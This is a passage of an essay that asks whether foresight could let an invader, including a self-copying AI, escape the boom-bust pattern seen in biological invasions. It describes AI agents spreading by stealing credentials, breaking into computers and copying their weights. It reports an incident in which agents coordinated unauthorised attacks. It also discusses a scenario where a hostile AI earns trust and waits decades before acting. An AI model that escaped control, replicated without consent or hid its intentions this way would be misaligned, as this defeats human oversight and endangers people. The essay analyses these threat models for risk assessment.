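# Whether foresight lets an invader escape the boom-bust pattern

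## Invasions, natural enemies and the meaning of foresight

A biological invasion occurs when a species establishes itself and spreads in a place where it did not live before. Some invaders stay abundant for decades. Others multiply to enormous numbers and then collapse, a pattern ecologists call boom and bust. Some arguments about artificial intelligence draw on this pattern. The optimistic inference is that if invaders tend to collapse once diseases, predators or competitors catch up with them, an AI system that copied itself from machine to machine would probably run into similar checks. The usual reply is that a species cannot plan but an AI system might, and that humans, who can plan, settled whole continents without collapsing. Judging that reply requires knowing what makes populations crash and what foresight would add.

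Consider the tawny crazy ant, a South American species now spreading along the Gulf Coast of the United States. Where it takes hold it nests in nearly every available cavity and wipes out most native ants. LeBrun, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect*, followed 15 local populations over nine years. Some of them picked up a microsporidian, a spore-forming parasite related to fungi that lives inside the ants' cells. Every population that carried the parasite shrank, and 62% of them vanished. To test whether the parasite was the cause, the researchers put infected ants into two more populations. Within seven months nearly every nest there had the disease, and in under three years both populations were gone, while uninfected ones elsewhere showed no downward trend. (One of the two sites turned out to have had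 a trace of infection already, so the other is the cleaner test.)

The ants' social life helped the disease spread. Tawny crazy ants in Texas all behave as one colony, so workers move freely between neighbouring nests and feed one another. Infected workers pass the parasite to larvae, which grow into workers that die too young to sustain the nest through winter, when it raises almost no brood.

Tawny crazy ants might have avoided their crash if they had foreseen it. Natural infections took four to seven years to bring a population to local extinction, and a planner who understood the disease could have used that time to cut traffic between nests, keep infected workers away from larvae and move healthy ants to clean ground. Ants cannot act on a prediction in this way, though the people studying them can. In *Tawny Crazy Ant (Nylanderia fulva) Study*, LeBrun and Uyeki (2026) used infection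 levels from autumn 2024 to forecast the collapse of a population near Austin that they had deliberately infected. A year later, its numbers were at 4.5% of the 2024 figure. Meanwhile, the same ant kept appearing at new sites in the county, so a local population can collapse while the species as a whole is still spreading.

### What counts as a boom and a bust

*Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017) defines the pattern as a rapid rise from zero or a low base to a high value, followed by a drop to a level that stays substantially below the peak and may be zero. It divides the pattern into pre-boom, boom, bust and post-bust phases. In the pre-boom phase the species is absent or scarce, sometimes for a long time. An analysis of 197 introduced plants, cited in *The impacts of biological invasions*, found lags of 3 to 140 years before a plant became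 markedly invasive. In the post-bust phase the population persists at a lower level or dies out.

A solitary bust happens once and lasts. In a recurring boom-bust, the population recovers and falls again, at regular or irregular intervals and sometimes by less each time. *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* gives the reindeer of St Matthew Island as an example of a solitary bust. It also describes how the myxoma virus in the 1950s and a haemorrhagic disease virus in 1995 each cut Australia's rabbit densities by more than 90%. Both times, rabbit and virus evolved in response to each other and the rabbits recovered, so anyone who looked only at the years just after a virus arrived would have wrongly concluded that Australia's rabbit problem was over.

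Strayer and colleagues set no numerical threshold for the decline, because populations of trees and plankton change at such different speeds. In practice, the term covers declines of very different sizes. Of 29 studies that measured the decline, nine reported a fall of 50 to 74% and ten a fall of more than 98%. The size of the decline matters for the optimistic inference, because a very harmful population may still do a lot of harm after falling by half.

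### How an invader loses its enemies and gains new ones

The explanation ecologists offer most often depends on enemies. Here, an enemy is anything living or organised that reduces an invader's numbers, including predators, diseases, pests, competitors and human opponents.

Harrowbell, a hypothetical annual plant, drops 100 seeds and dies. In its home valley a rust fungus, a seed-eating beetle and crowding kill 99 of them, and the survivor replaces its parent, so the population holds steady. A trader then carries a few seeds overseas without the rust or the beetle, and three seeds in every hundred survive instead of one. The population triples each year, so ten plants become about 590,000 in ten years. Ecologists call this advantage enemy release. It may grow over time, because where enemies are few, the plants that put less into defence and more into growth leave the most offspring.

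Enemies then arrive by two routes. Somebody eventually imports nursery stock with the old rust on it, and a local leaf-eating insect that lives on a native relative of harrowbell begins to feed on harrowbell too. The insect's descendants get better at it. Both enemies do well because harrowbell now grows in dense stands. Ecologists call this build-up enemy accumulation. If it cuts survival to one seed in two hundred, the population halves every year, and after ten years fewer than 600 plants remain.

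But if the new enemies only push survival from three seeds in a hundred back down to one, harrowbell stops spreading and stays as common as it is. Accumulating enemies cause a bust only if losses exceed replacement, and a fast-breeding species can withstand very heavy losses. Strayer and colleagues report that in the Hudson River, the yearly death rate of invading zebra mussels rose from 46% to over 99% across the first 20 years, partly because native crabs learned to eat them. The number of mussels did not fall, because enough young ones settled each year to replace those that died.

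Invaders' release from natural enemies is often large. *Diversity and pathogenicity of Alternaria species associated with the invasive plant* cites a study of 473 European plant species growing wild in the United States, which carried on average 84% fewer kinds of fungus there than in their home range. In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) measured leaf damage on 16 plant species in Europe and Australia and found six to seven times as much in Europe.

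It is less clear how long the advantage lasts. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010), in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*, found that plants introduced 400 years ago carried six times as many pathogen species as those introduced 40 years ago. Xirocostas and colleagues found no link between leaf damage and time since introduction, but they studied only 16 species, and leaf damage is a different measure from the number of pathogen species. A meta-analysis cited by Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, found that enemy release can last as little as 50 years. None of these results suggests that enemies would check an invader quickly, so one that does its damage within a decade may do so before most of its enemies arrive.

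Dickie and colleagues go further and doubt that accumulating enemies hurts successful invaders much. Many invasive plants carry more generalist enemies than their native neighbours do, but dominate anyway because they grow fast. The enemies multiply on the invader and spread to slower-growing natives, which suffer more, so the invader ends up benefiting.

Populations also crash for reasons that have little to do with enemies left behind at home:

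- Delayed feedback: births respond to how crowded the place was some time ago, so the population overshoots, meaning that it grows past the level its surroundings can sustain, and then falls, in extreme cases to zero.
- Exhausted resources: the invader uses up or spoils what it lives on, as smooth cordgrass did in the Yangtze estuary, where it spread for five years and then declined as the sediment gathering around it raised the ground and shortened the time the tide covered it.
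- A later invader: quagga mussels spread more slowly than zebra mussels but usually outcompete them, so zebra mussels often boom in a lake and then give way a few years after the quaggas arrive.
- Genetic weakness: a population founded by a handful of individuals has little variety, and one new disease or one extreme season can hit all of its members alike.
- Human control: people poison, trap or harvest the invader, or release a predator or disease against it.

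Enemies here also include later invaders and human opponents. They have separate entries because they call for different defences.

Sorting real cases into these categories is difficult. Strayer and colleagues examined 56 papers on boom-bust in introduced populations and found that 35 only proposed a cause, 16 demonstrated one and five gave none. They expect several causes to act together in most cases. Native species can also show the pattern. Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, found it among native waterbirds returning to restored Spanish wetlands. A crash by itself is therefore weak evidence that natural enemies caused it.

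### Four ways of meeting a threat

In this comparison, foresight means acting on a prediction of a threat before the threat does harm. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf, Jonathan Redshaw and Adam Bulley, who wrote a book on foresight, use the word more broadly. In an interview with The Psychologist, they describe it as the ability to anticipate events and act accordingly, which includes planning for opportunities.

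Much in nature looks like foresight but is not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a scheme that helps to sort the cases, which Godfrey-Smith (2018) reviews and extends in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error. Popperian creatures can try out an action in their heads before risking it. Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to draw on what others have found out.

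Natural selection alone, or blind adaptation, can prepare organisms for the future. The gut bacterium *E. coli* switches on its genes for digesting maltose a couple of hours before it reaches the part of the gut where maltose is plentiful. Young squirrels store food before they have ever lived through a winter. *Instinct vs. Insight* (Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley) explains both in the same way. *E. coli* has always met lactose before maltose, and winter has always followed autumn, so the lineages that happened to prepare left more descendants. This works only for conditions that recur. A population adapts to a new threat by losing the members that cannot cope with it, as the rabbits did when nine in ten of them died.

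Individual learning is quicker. A nematode worm with 302 neurons will avoid a food that has made it sick, and Godfrey-Smith describes sea anemones that become less bold after losing a fight. He also stresses that very simple animals can learn that one event signals another, so limited prediction is ancient and needs only a simple nervous system. Still, the animal has to live through the bad experience, or through something that regularly went with it, before it can learn, so individual learning is no use against a disease that kills on first contact.

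Inherited know-how gets around this by letting people benefit from harm that others suffered. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* uses bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, to illustrate what tradition can do. Long leaching and toasting make the root edible. A clever cook might shorten the recipe because the food seemed fine, but small remaining amounts of cyanide, which nobody can taste, still do serious damage over the years. Cooks who follow the tradition stay healthy without knowing why it works. But this kind of know-how builds up over generations in a particular place, and an invader is new to the place it enters.

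Selection, learning and tradition all depend on harm that somebody has already suffered. Foresight can anticipate a threat that has had no previous victim, because it can combine things already known into a sequence that has never happened. Two dolphins at Disney World struggled to do this. They had learned to drop a weight into a box and then poke a stick inside for a reward, with about fifteen seconds before a door closed. When the experimenters put the stick over 80 feet away, the dolphins still dropped the weight first, found the door shut and gave up, although fetching the stick beforehand would have solved the problem. Suddendorf and colleagues conclude that dolphins can plan to some extent, but that their foresight is quite restricted.

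It seems best to treat foresight as a matter of degree. An invader might foresee famine but not disease, or foresee both but be unable to act.

### What a prediction would let an invader do

An invader that foresaw a crash could avoid overshoot by limiting its own growth, whether the overshoot came from delayed feedback or exhausted resources. Invading predators and grazers often eat more than the local food supply can bear. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* describes the expected course: fast growth, depleted prey, a halt, and sometimes a decline that comes late enough for observers to blame something else. Restraint would also slow diseases that spread best in crowds, and it might keep human opponents from bothering to act. But restraint has to be general, because if only half the population holds back, the other half eats the food that the first half leaves.

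Preparation makes a population harder to kill without slowing its growth. Against accumulating enemies, it could mean quarantine, scattered settlements that do not mix, stored reserves, or defences kept up even while they seem wasteful. Bringing in new stock before disease arrives is also the obvious way to address genetic weakness. Where the invader slowly spoils its own ground, as the cordgrass does, preparing might mean moving on in time. Preparation cannot raise the limit set by the food supply unless the invader can also produce more food, as farmers do.

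The invader could also attack first. It might destroy a competitor while that competitor is still rare, kill the animals that carry a disease, or disable human opponents before they organise. This works only against causes of a bust that involve an enemy, not against a delayed birth rate, depleted food or a lack of genetic variety. A successful attack on predators could also make overshoot worse by removing a limit on the invader's numbers.

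Human control differs from the other causes of a bust because people can predict too. A rust fungus does not plan a new approach when harrowbell prepares for it, but a pest manager who sees the poison failing will try something else. The benefit of foresight against people therefore has to be worked out separately from its benefit against fungi and beetles.

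## The case that a spreading AI would be checked as invaders are

Land managers already argue about a biological version of the optimistic inference, that if harmful invaders usually fade on their own, the cheapest policy is to wait. Strayer and colleagues found that idea in several popular books about introduced species. They also cite a Dutch survey in which an overwhelming majority of respondents believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion.

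Nobody seems to have published the argument about AI in full. The writers who do compare AI with an invasive species tend to mean it as a warning, as in TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, an article on a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The optimistic version draws on ecology and on writers who expect society to adapt to AI, and none of them holds all of it. It runs as follows:

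1. An AI system that copied itself onto machines whose owners had not agreed to run it would be an invader in the same sense as an introduced species.
2. Invaders that multiply fast usually go through a bust.
3. Busts come mainly from enemies that arrive late or adapt, and that do better the more common the invader becomes.
4. A spreading AI would also meet enemies that improved as it spread, such as security teams, governments and rival AI systems.
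5. Those enemies would destroy copies faster than the AI could replace them, and soon enough to prevent lasting harm.
6. Enemies would therefore probably check a self-spreading AI.

### The argument at its strongest

An advocate can argue from the mechanism rather than from what invaders usually do. Disease spreads more easily between crowded hosts, a predator gains more from learning to eat a common prey than a rare one, and people organise against a nuisance once enough of them suffer from it. If these effects hold, the share of the invader's population lost each year rises as that population grows, and may eventually exceed the rate of replacement.

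Researchers have begun to apply ecology's population models to AI. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derived three indicators of risk from such models. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled the spread of an invading population of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents can multiply by stealing credentials for paid AI services, by breaking into computers and running freely downloadable models there, or by copying their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside servers. The population shrinks when agents use up their computing budget, lose access to a machine, or are detected or shut down.

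In each round, a population of N cooperating agents makes one joint attempt to add more. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds κ new agents for every existing one. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the agents drops out. The expected change over a round is therefore

N × (κ p(N) − μ).

Suppose that a successful attempt adds one new agent for every two existing ones (κ = 0.5), and that 40% of attempts succeed. The population then gains 20% per round on average. If it also loses 10% per round, its net growth is 10%. If defenders improve as it spreads and losses reach 25%, it shrinks by 5% per round.

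Crawley and Tanaka keep the loss rate fixed in their model. They say a natural extension would be to let it rise with the population, because a larger population may be easier to detect. Enemy accumulation would enter the model through this rising loss rate. The optimistic inference that a spreading AI would be checked holds only if the rate rises steeply enough.

The model gives two reasons to think a spreading AI could be checked. First, an attempt can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the population can't gain more than κ per round however well its members cooperate. In the example, enemies that removed more than half of the agents in every round would be certain to shrink the population on average. Second, if agents need one another's help to spread, the population dwindles once it falls below a critical size, even though each agent is as capable as before. Ecologists call this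 a strong Allee effect. Defenders would then only have to push the population below that size, without hunting down the last copy.

Above the threshold, the same effect works against the defenders, because each new agent makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka stress that we may learn little about a large group of agents from a small one that fails to spread in a test. They also assume that computers and credentials never run short, which makes their invader harder to stop than a real one might be.

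### What writers on AI contribute

The fullest account of how society would push back is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They favour resilience, by which they mean acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They want most defences to be downstream of the AI model, in the systems an attacker would have to get through.

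A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse will either block honest users or let fraudsters through. Mail filters, browser warnings and security features in the operating system work regardless of who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against an AI that acts against its makers' wishes, including one that escapes and copies itself. They add that defenders can use AI to probe their own systems and repair flaws before an attacker finds them.

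This supports the claim that a spreading AI would meet capable enemies. It doesn't support the rest of the chain, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject some of it. They object to treating AI as akin to a separate species. They also hold that AI risk has no useful reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to read off a probability, and a list of biological invasions would be just such a set. (They doubt, too, that AI will forecast political events much better than trained people can, which bears on how well an invader could foresee its opponents.)

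They are confident partly because they expect badly behaved systems to fail in low-stakes use, long before anyone trusts them with more. One recent case fits this expectation poorly. In what Crawley and Tanaka call the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, AI agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, used it to share security flaws they had found, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. Downstream defences may have limited the damage, but the developer's early checks had not prevented the attacks.

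Resilience also has a drawback. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making strong AI widely available, partly so that defenders can use it, but they concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Crawley and Tanaka's agents spread in part by running freely downloadable models on stolen machines, so a policy that equips more defenders may also give the invader more to spread with.

The essay warns that when many applications rely on one model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them. That warning also supports the optimist's case. Copies of a single escaped AI would share their flaws, so an opponent who learned to disable one might be able to disable them all. Low genetic variation can expose a living invader in a similar way, though it does not guarantee a bust. Strayer and colleagues note that some invaders with very little genetic variation have done extremely well, and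 cite Japanese knotweed in Britain.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez gives a different reason for reassurance in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay about AI with general abilities at or above human level. He argues that powerful parties with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. Humans could probably wipe out jellyfish if they made it a priority, but divers find it easier to swim somewhere else. Destroying a rival also tends to become harder the further it goes, because the survivors retaliate. Greater ability would make destruction easier for an AI, but it would also make avoidance and cooperation easier, so he sees no reason to expect the odds to move towards catastrophe.

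He describes restraint by the stronger party, and a population can be restrained without shrinking. An AI that left people alone might remain on millions of machines permanently. His evidence is also biased towards peace. Most of the pairs of species he has in mind never compete for anything, and species that humans have already exterminated are left out of the count. He grants that human indifference has harmed many rainforest plants and animals. A spreading AI that needed the same computers and electricity as people would compete with them more closely than divers do with jellyfish.

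The philosopher Maarten Boudry is optimistic about the period before an AI starts to spread, whereas the optimistic inference is about what happens afterwards. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he treats today's AI systems as domesticated, because people decide which of them get copied and can favour the obedient ones. But he and his co-author Simon Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger. Boudry points out that attacks on a pest make it tougher, since the survivors are the ones that breed, and that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. According to TechRadar, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that any imperfect attempt to control how AI systems reproduce will favour traits that help them escape.

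### Invaders that enemies have cut down

In some cases, an enemy seems to have reduced an invader's numbers. The tawny crazy ant is the clearest, because researchers introduced a parasite and watched the ants disappear. Lionfish are a less certain case over a much larger area. These venomous fish from the Indian and Pacific Oceans spread through the western Atlantic with little apparent trouble from native predators or parasites. In the northern Gulf of Mexico, their numbers rose rapidly from 2010 to 2014 and then levelled off.

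In August 2017, lionfish with open skin ulcers began to appear in the northern Gulf of Mexico. *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* reports that 395 of the 988 fish examined that month (40%) had them. The researchers had already been surveying 45 artificial and 15 natural reefs with remotely operated underwater vehicles, so they could measure the change. By late 2018, lionfish density had fallen by 77 to 79% on the most crowded artificial reefs and by 75% on the natural ones. The share of young fish in the catch was 84% lower in May 2018 than in May 2014.

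Crowding seems to have mattered, because lionfish declined less on artificial reefs where divers had thinned them out in earlier experiments, and by the end of 2018 these reefs and the crowded ones had similar densities. A disease that passes more easily between close neighbours would produce that pattern. It would also have reduced the region's lionfish substantially, which fishing had not done. Commercial landings rose about eightfold between 2015 and 2017, but an earlier estimate put the increase needed at around a hundredfold.

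Still, nobody had identified an infectious cause, and the researchers call their evidence correlative. Three hurricanes crossed the northern Gulf in 2017, and one brought up cold water that lowered the bottom temperature by more than 11°C. The population also showed signs of recovery. By October 2018 the share of young fish was back to about its level of four years earlier. The researchers doubt the crash will be permanent, since lionfish from elsewhere can restock the reefs.

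Enemies can also build up on plants over time. A plant may encourage soil organisms that make the ground worse for its own kind, an effect known as negative soil feedback. Diez and colleagues (2010), whom Strayer and colleagues cite, found that this feedback builds up over time on introduced plants. Stricker and colleagues (2016) found that new pathogens had emerged and accumulated on invasive stiltgrass and were suppressing it. Both findings support enemy accumulation as a mechanism, but neither amounts to a bust, because a plant can grow less well than before and still dominate a forest floor.

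Australia's rabbits went through a bust after each of the two viruses arrived, and both viruses reached the country because people wanted to control the rabbits. The population then recovered through blind adaptation, because the survivors were disproportionately resistant and passed their resistance on. Outbreaks of both diseases still recur, with effects that vary widely by place and season. So an enemy that kills nine in ten of an invader's members across a continent can fail to end the invasion, even when the invader has no foresight.

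### How often invaders bust

Cases like these show that busts happen, but the inference holds only if busts are usual, and ecologists disagree about whether they are. In an influential 1996 book, Mark Williamson described the boom-bust pattern as "not common". Simberloff and Gibbons (2004) looked for introduced populations believed to have fallen by at least 90% in less than 30 years, and concluded that "spontaneous population crashes are a minor phenomenon in invasion biology". Aagaard and Lockwood (2016) studied introduced birds and counted a fall of 90% within ten years of the peak as a collapse. They found many collapses, and suggested that severe, rapid and lasting declines may be common among introduced populations.

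The later study found more crashes even though its definition was stricter, requiring a fall of the same size in a third of the time. Differences in the data may explain this, since Simberloff and Gibbons complained that reliable long-term records were scarce, and a review can't include crashes that nobody recorded. Birds may also differ from other invaders.

The papers that Strayer and colleagues reviewed can't settle the question, because most are about populations that seemed to have crashed. About two in five covered ten years or less. In a record that short, an ordinary fluctuation with one rise and one fall looks the same as a boom and a bust.

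#### Why measuring from the peak exaggerates busts

Most ecologists who measure a bust compare the highest count with a later low one. If a population stays at about 1,000 for 30 years, with counts that vary by roughly 30% from year to year because of weather and counting error, one count of about 1,600 and a later one of about 450 would not be unusual. A researcher who compared the two would report a fall of about 70%, even though the population had stayed at about 1,000.

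Choosing the highest count causes the problem, because chance probably pushed the number up that year. Later counts will therefore tend to be lower even if the population does not shrink. Strayer and colleagues tested the method on simulated populations with no busts built in and found that it often reported busts anyway. The error was worse when the data varied more, and smoothing the data helped somewhat. They suspect that some published busts are exaggerated or spurious.

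A better method looks for a lasting change in the average level by testing whether several consecutive years differ from the years before by more than chance would explain. In the same simulations, a test of this kind raised few false alarms, but it tended to detect a bust several years after the bust had begun. Anyone watching a fast invader for signs of decline would face the same delay.

#### A forty-year record of colonising birds

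Oro and Tirabassi applied this second kind of test to native waterbirds, 47 species that were recolonising 53 Spanish wetlands between 1984 and 2023. The study avoids much of the bias in the older literature because it covers every species the monitoring staff recorded, including those that never became common. For the 102 combinations of species and wetland with enough birds to analyse, the results were:

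| Pattern over the 40 years | Share of the 102 populations |
|---|---|
| One boom and bust | 62% |
| Several booms and busts | 15% |
| Steady rise | 15% |
| Steady decline | 7% |
| Other | 2% |

On these figures, more than three-quarters of the populations went through a boom and a bust. But the definition was broad, since any rise in the average level followed by a fall could qualify. Oro and Tirabassi therefore also applied a stricter definition, which required a peak averaging more than 50 breeding pairs, a starting level below 10, and a final level less than half of the peak. Only 13 of the 102 populations, about 13%, met it. The stricter definition is closer to what the optimistic inference requires.

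In another 538 combinations of species and wetland, the birds never became common, and a typical stay lasted a little over four years. Overall, only about a fifth of colonisations led to long-term persistence. Failures like these usually go unrecorded, so lists of famous invaders overstate how often introductions succeed. Such failures may be the most encouraging ecological evidence for optimists, because an AI that got loose might likewise die out before anyone noticed.

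How reassuring that is depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of taking hold, ten attempts would produce at least one lasting population about 90% of the time. Birds move between wetlands and come from healthy populations elsewhere, so the one-in-five figure is not an estimate for AI.

### Losses that an invader can absorb

Even where enemies accumulate, the invader may replace its losses, as the zebra mussels of the Hudson River did. Their yearly death rate rose from 46% to over 99%, so the young that settled each year had to replace about 99 of every hundred mussels instead of 46. That is little more than a doubling, which a mussel that releases enormous numbers of eggs can manage.

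Software may be more like the mussel than the reindeer in this respect. Copying a program is easy, and a population limited mainly by its access to computers could lose most of its members every week and recover, provided it kept finding new machines. The percentage of copies destroyed would then be a poor guide to whether defenders were winning. Their success would depend on whether they also closed off the machines and stolen credentials that the AI used to replace its losses.

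In the early years, the mussels sharply reduced the river's zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in the water. That harm later shrank although the number of mussels did not, apparently because the sizes of the mussels had changed. Between 1993 and 2013, there was almost no correlation between the number of mussels in the river and the amount of zooplankton. Enemies may therefore limit an invader's effects while its numbers stay high. Similarly, defences that kept a spreading AI out of hospitals, banks and power stations would be very valuable even if they left many copies running.

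An invader can be checked by another that has a greater effect. When quagga mussels displaced zebra mussels in much of the Great Lakes, the total number of mussels and their effect on the lakes grew vastly. If one AI system drove out another, the losing system would have been checked, but people might be worse off than before.

### What causes the best-documented busts

Enemies don't explain every bust. Burrowing worms of the genus *Marenzelleria* reached the Neva estuary, near St Petersburg, by 1997 and multiplied rapidly from 2009, after a lack of oxygen had killed much of the native bottom-dwelling life. Golubkov and Golubkov (2024), in *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability*, sampled seven sites there each August from 2014 to 2023 and found that the average mass of worms per square metre fell almost a hundredfold.

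Fish and other predators have little effect on these worms, which hide in deep burrows. The worms did best in deeper, saltier water, and worst where the water was warm and rich in algae. Golubkov and Golubkov think that largely climate-driven shifts in these conditions may have contributed to the decline. Their evidence is correlational, but if they are right, the bust gives no reason to expect enemies to cause a similar decline in an invader living in conditions that suit it.

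Strayer and colleagues also hypothesize that busts are especially likely in small, isolated places such as islands and lakes. There, food runs out sooner, crowded animals have nowhere to go, and no newcomers arrive to add genetic variety. The internet is large and connected almost everywhere. An AI that could no longer survive in one company's network could try another's, so it would be more like an invader on a continent than one on an island.

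The best-documented cause of busts is deliberate human control. Strayer and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that when researchers proposed this cause, they had demonstrated it a larger share of the time than when they proposed any other. This supports the claim that a spreading AI would meet effective enemies, since its main opponents would also be people, who can plan. But human control doesn't always work. Fifteen years of harvesting the lake trout introduced to Yellowstone Lake had not produced a bust, and a population held down by harvesting can recover when the harvesting stops. Biological control, such as releasing a disease or a predator, can last longer.

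If an invader declined because people suppressed it, that also doesn't show it would have declined on its own. Much of the best evidence for busts comes from sustained efforts to suppress invaders, so it would be a mistake to cite that evidence as a reason to wait. Strayer and colleagues call a policy of doing nothing, in the hope that a harmful invader will soon go away, particularly unwise.

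## The case that foresight removes the check

The main evidence that foresight removes the check on an invader is our own species. This argument is the usual reply to the optimistic inference that an invader able to plan could escape a bust. Humans settled nearly every kind of land on Earth, including places with unfamiliar animals, plants and weather. How often the settlers' numbers later collapsed is a question for archaeologists. The theory behind the argument explains why a reasoning species might be hard to check at all.

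### Attacking within a lifetime, defending over generations

In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they survive by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating, wherever they live. The psychologist Steven Pinker develops the idea in *The cognitive niche* (2010). He starts from the well-known fact that, apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Prey therefore evolve speed, armour or poison, and predators evolve ways past these defences, with each change taking many generations. But a human hunter can design a trap, try it and improve it within weeks. The prey can respond mainly by evolving, and by the time they have, the hunters may be using a different method.

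Pinker's example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live several feet underground in burrows with more than one entrance. The hunters look for a cloud of insects that gathers only at burrows in use. They light a smoky fire at the entrance, watch where else smoke comes out, and seal those holes with dirt. Then they listen at the ground and dig. On one hunt they dug several holes and found nothing, so a man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it until the others heard the knot knocking. They dug above the sound and found the armadillo.

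Sealing the holes is foresight on a small scale, because it blocks an escape the armadillo has not yet tried. Armadillos would have to evolve different burrows or habits to defeat the method, whereas the hunters changed their tactics in the middle of a hunt. Pinker adds that language lets one hunter share a discovery with everyone else, and that early humans probably wiped out many large animals wherever they first arrived.

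Foresight has less of a speed advantage against disease. A bacterium that divides once an hour goes through 8,760 generations a year, while a human generation takes about 25 years. Parasites and viruses have caused some of the best-known busts, and it is not obvious that a planner can adapt faster than enemies that evolve so quickly. For most of history people also did not know what caused infections, so they could not use that knowledge to plan a defence.

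### Humans as an invasive species

Curtis Marean, who led excavations at Pinnacle Point on the South African coast, describes humans as an invader in Scientific American's *How Homo sapiens Became the Ultimate Invasive Species*. He begins by asking why humans spread when they did. People who looked like us lived in Africa for tens of thousands of years without spreading far. One group reached the Middle East about 100,000 years ago but got no further. After 70,000 years ago, a small population left Africa, and its descendants settled nearly all the habitable world.

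Marean thinks advanced thinking was necessary but not enough without two other things. The first was a readiness to cooperate with unrelated people, which he believes is genetic. Shellfish beds on the southern African coast were worth defending because they stayed in one place and could yield up to 4,500 calories per hour of gathering. Groups fought over them, and the groups whose members cooperated best tended to win and pass the trait on. The second was weapons that kill from a distance. At Pinnacle Point, his team found stone tools about 71,000 years old that were too small to hold, which suggests people mounted them on darts or arrows.

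Marean's evidence about busts comes from comparing two cold periods. The human population shrank during a cold phase that lasted from about 195,000 to 125,000 years ago. Between 74,000 and 60,000 years ago, glacial conditions again made much of Africa inhospitable, but this time the population held up, and in South Africa it grew. He credits flexible social ties and better technology. With only two periods to compare, it is hard to tell which of their many differences mattered, and foresight may not be one of them. He attributes the cooperation to natural selection. A cold climate, unlike an enemy, also does not adapt to what people do.

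Marean thinks the Neanderthals most likely disappeared because invading modern humans saw them as competitors, attacked first and exterminated them. Other researchers think a changing climate had already weakened the Neanderthals and other archaic humans.

### Carrying the argument to AI

Pinker and Marean were explaining human evolution, and neither of them discusses AI in these works. Extending their reasoning to a self-spreading AI takes five premises:

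1. An invader that adapts blindly suffers harm before it adjusts. (True by definition.)
2. An invader with foresight can adjust before the harm arrives. (Partly true by definition, but whether it can act on what it predicts is empirical.)
3. Humans spread so widely because they had foresight, and it kept them from collapsing. (Empirical.)
4. A self-spreading AI would foresee its opponents' moves at least as well as human settlers foresaw the dangers they met. (Empirical, and likely to vary from system to system.)
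5. Its opponents would adjust more slowly than it did. (Empirical.)

If all five hold, the AI would escape the kind of bust that catches blind invaders.

The premise that opponents are slow is the hardest to apply to an AI, because its main opponents would be people, who can also reason. An AI might still outpace them by working around the clock in many copies, but the theory of the cognitive niche gives no estimate of the difference in speed between two reasoners.

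People who expect an AI to win such a contest often cite conquests, in which both sides could plan. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred men and went on to bring down a state of millions. The Incas could reason as well as the Spaniards, but planning did not save them. However, a civil war had divided the empire and epidemics had already weakened it. Pizarro exploited the war but did not cause it, and nobody planned the epidemics, so foresight was only part of his advantage.

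#### An invader that waits

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that a hostile and highly advanced AI might do nothing alarming for a very long time. Because it would not age, it might lose little by waiting decades. Meanwhile it could gather resources, earn trust and become part of power grids, finance, hospitals and supply chains until people could not manage without it. By the time it acted openly, they would have lost most of their capacity to resist.

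In Yampolskiy's scenario, a system with foresight holds back until its opponents' response no longer matters. This undercuts the hope, which Narayanan and Kapoor share, that badly behaved systems will fail in low-stakes use before anyone trusts them with more. A patient hostile system would behave well at that stage. But a safe system would too, so the scenario is hard to test by watching what a system does.

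Waiting has risks that he plays down. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody discovers the AI's intentions and shuts it down. The chance that it survives 20 years is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance is about 82%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only for an invader that hides very well or gains power quickly enough to justify the risk.

The human opponents would also improve during the wait, because people keep getting new AI tools, as Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She also doubts that many AI systems will have goals distant enough to make a long wait worthwhile. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so companies may have little reason to train systems that plan that far ahead. Such distant goals could still arise without anyone intending them.

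### What larger brains do for birds

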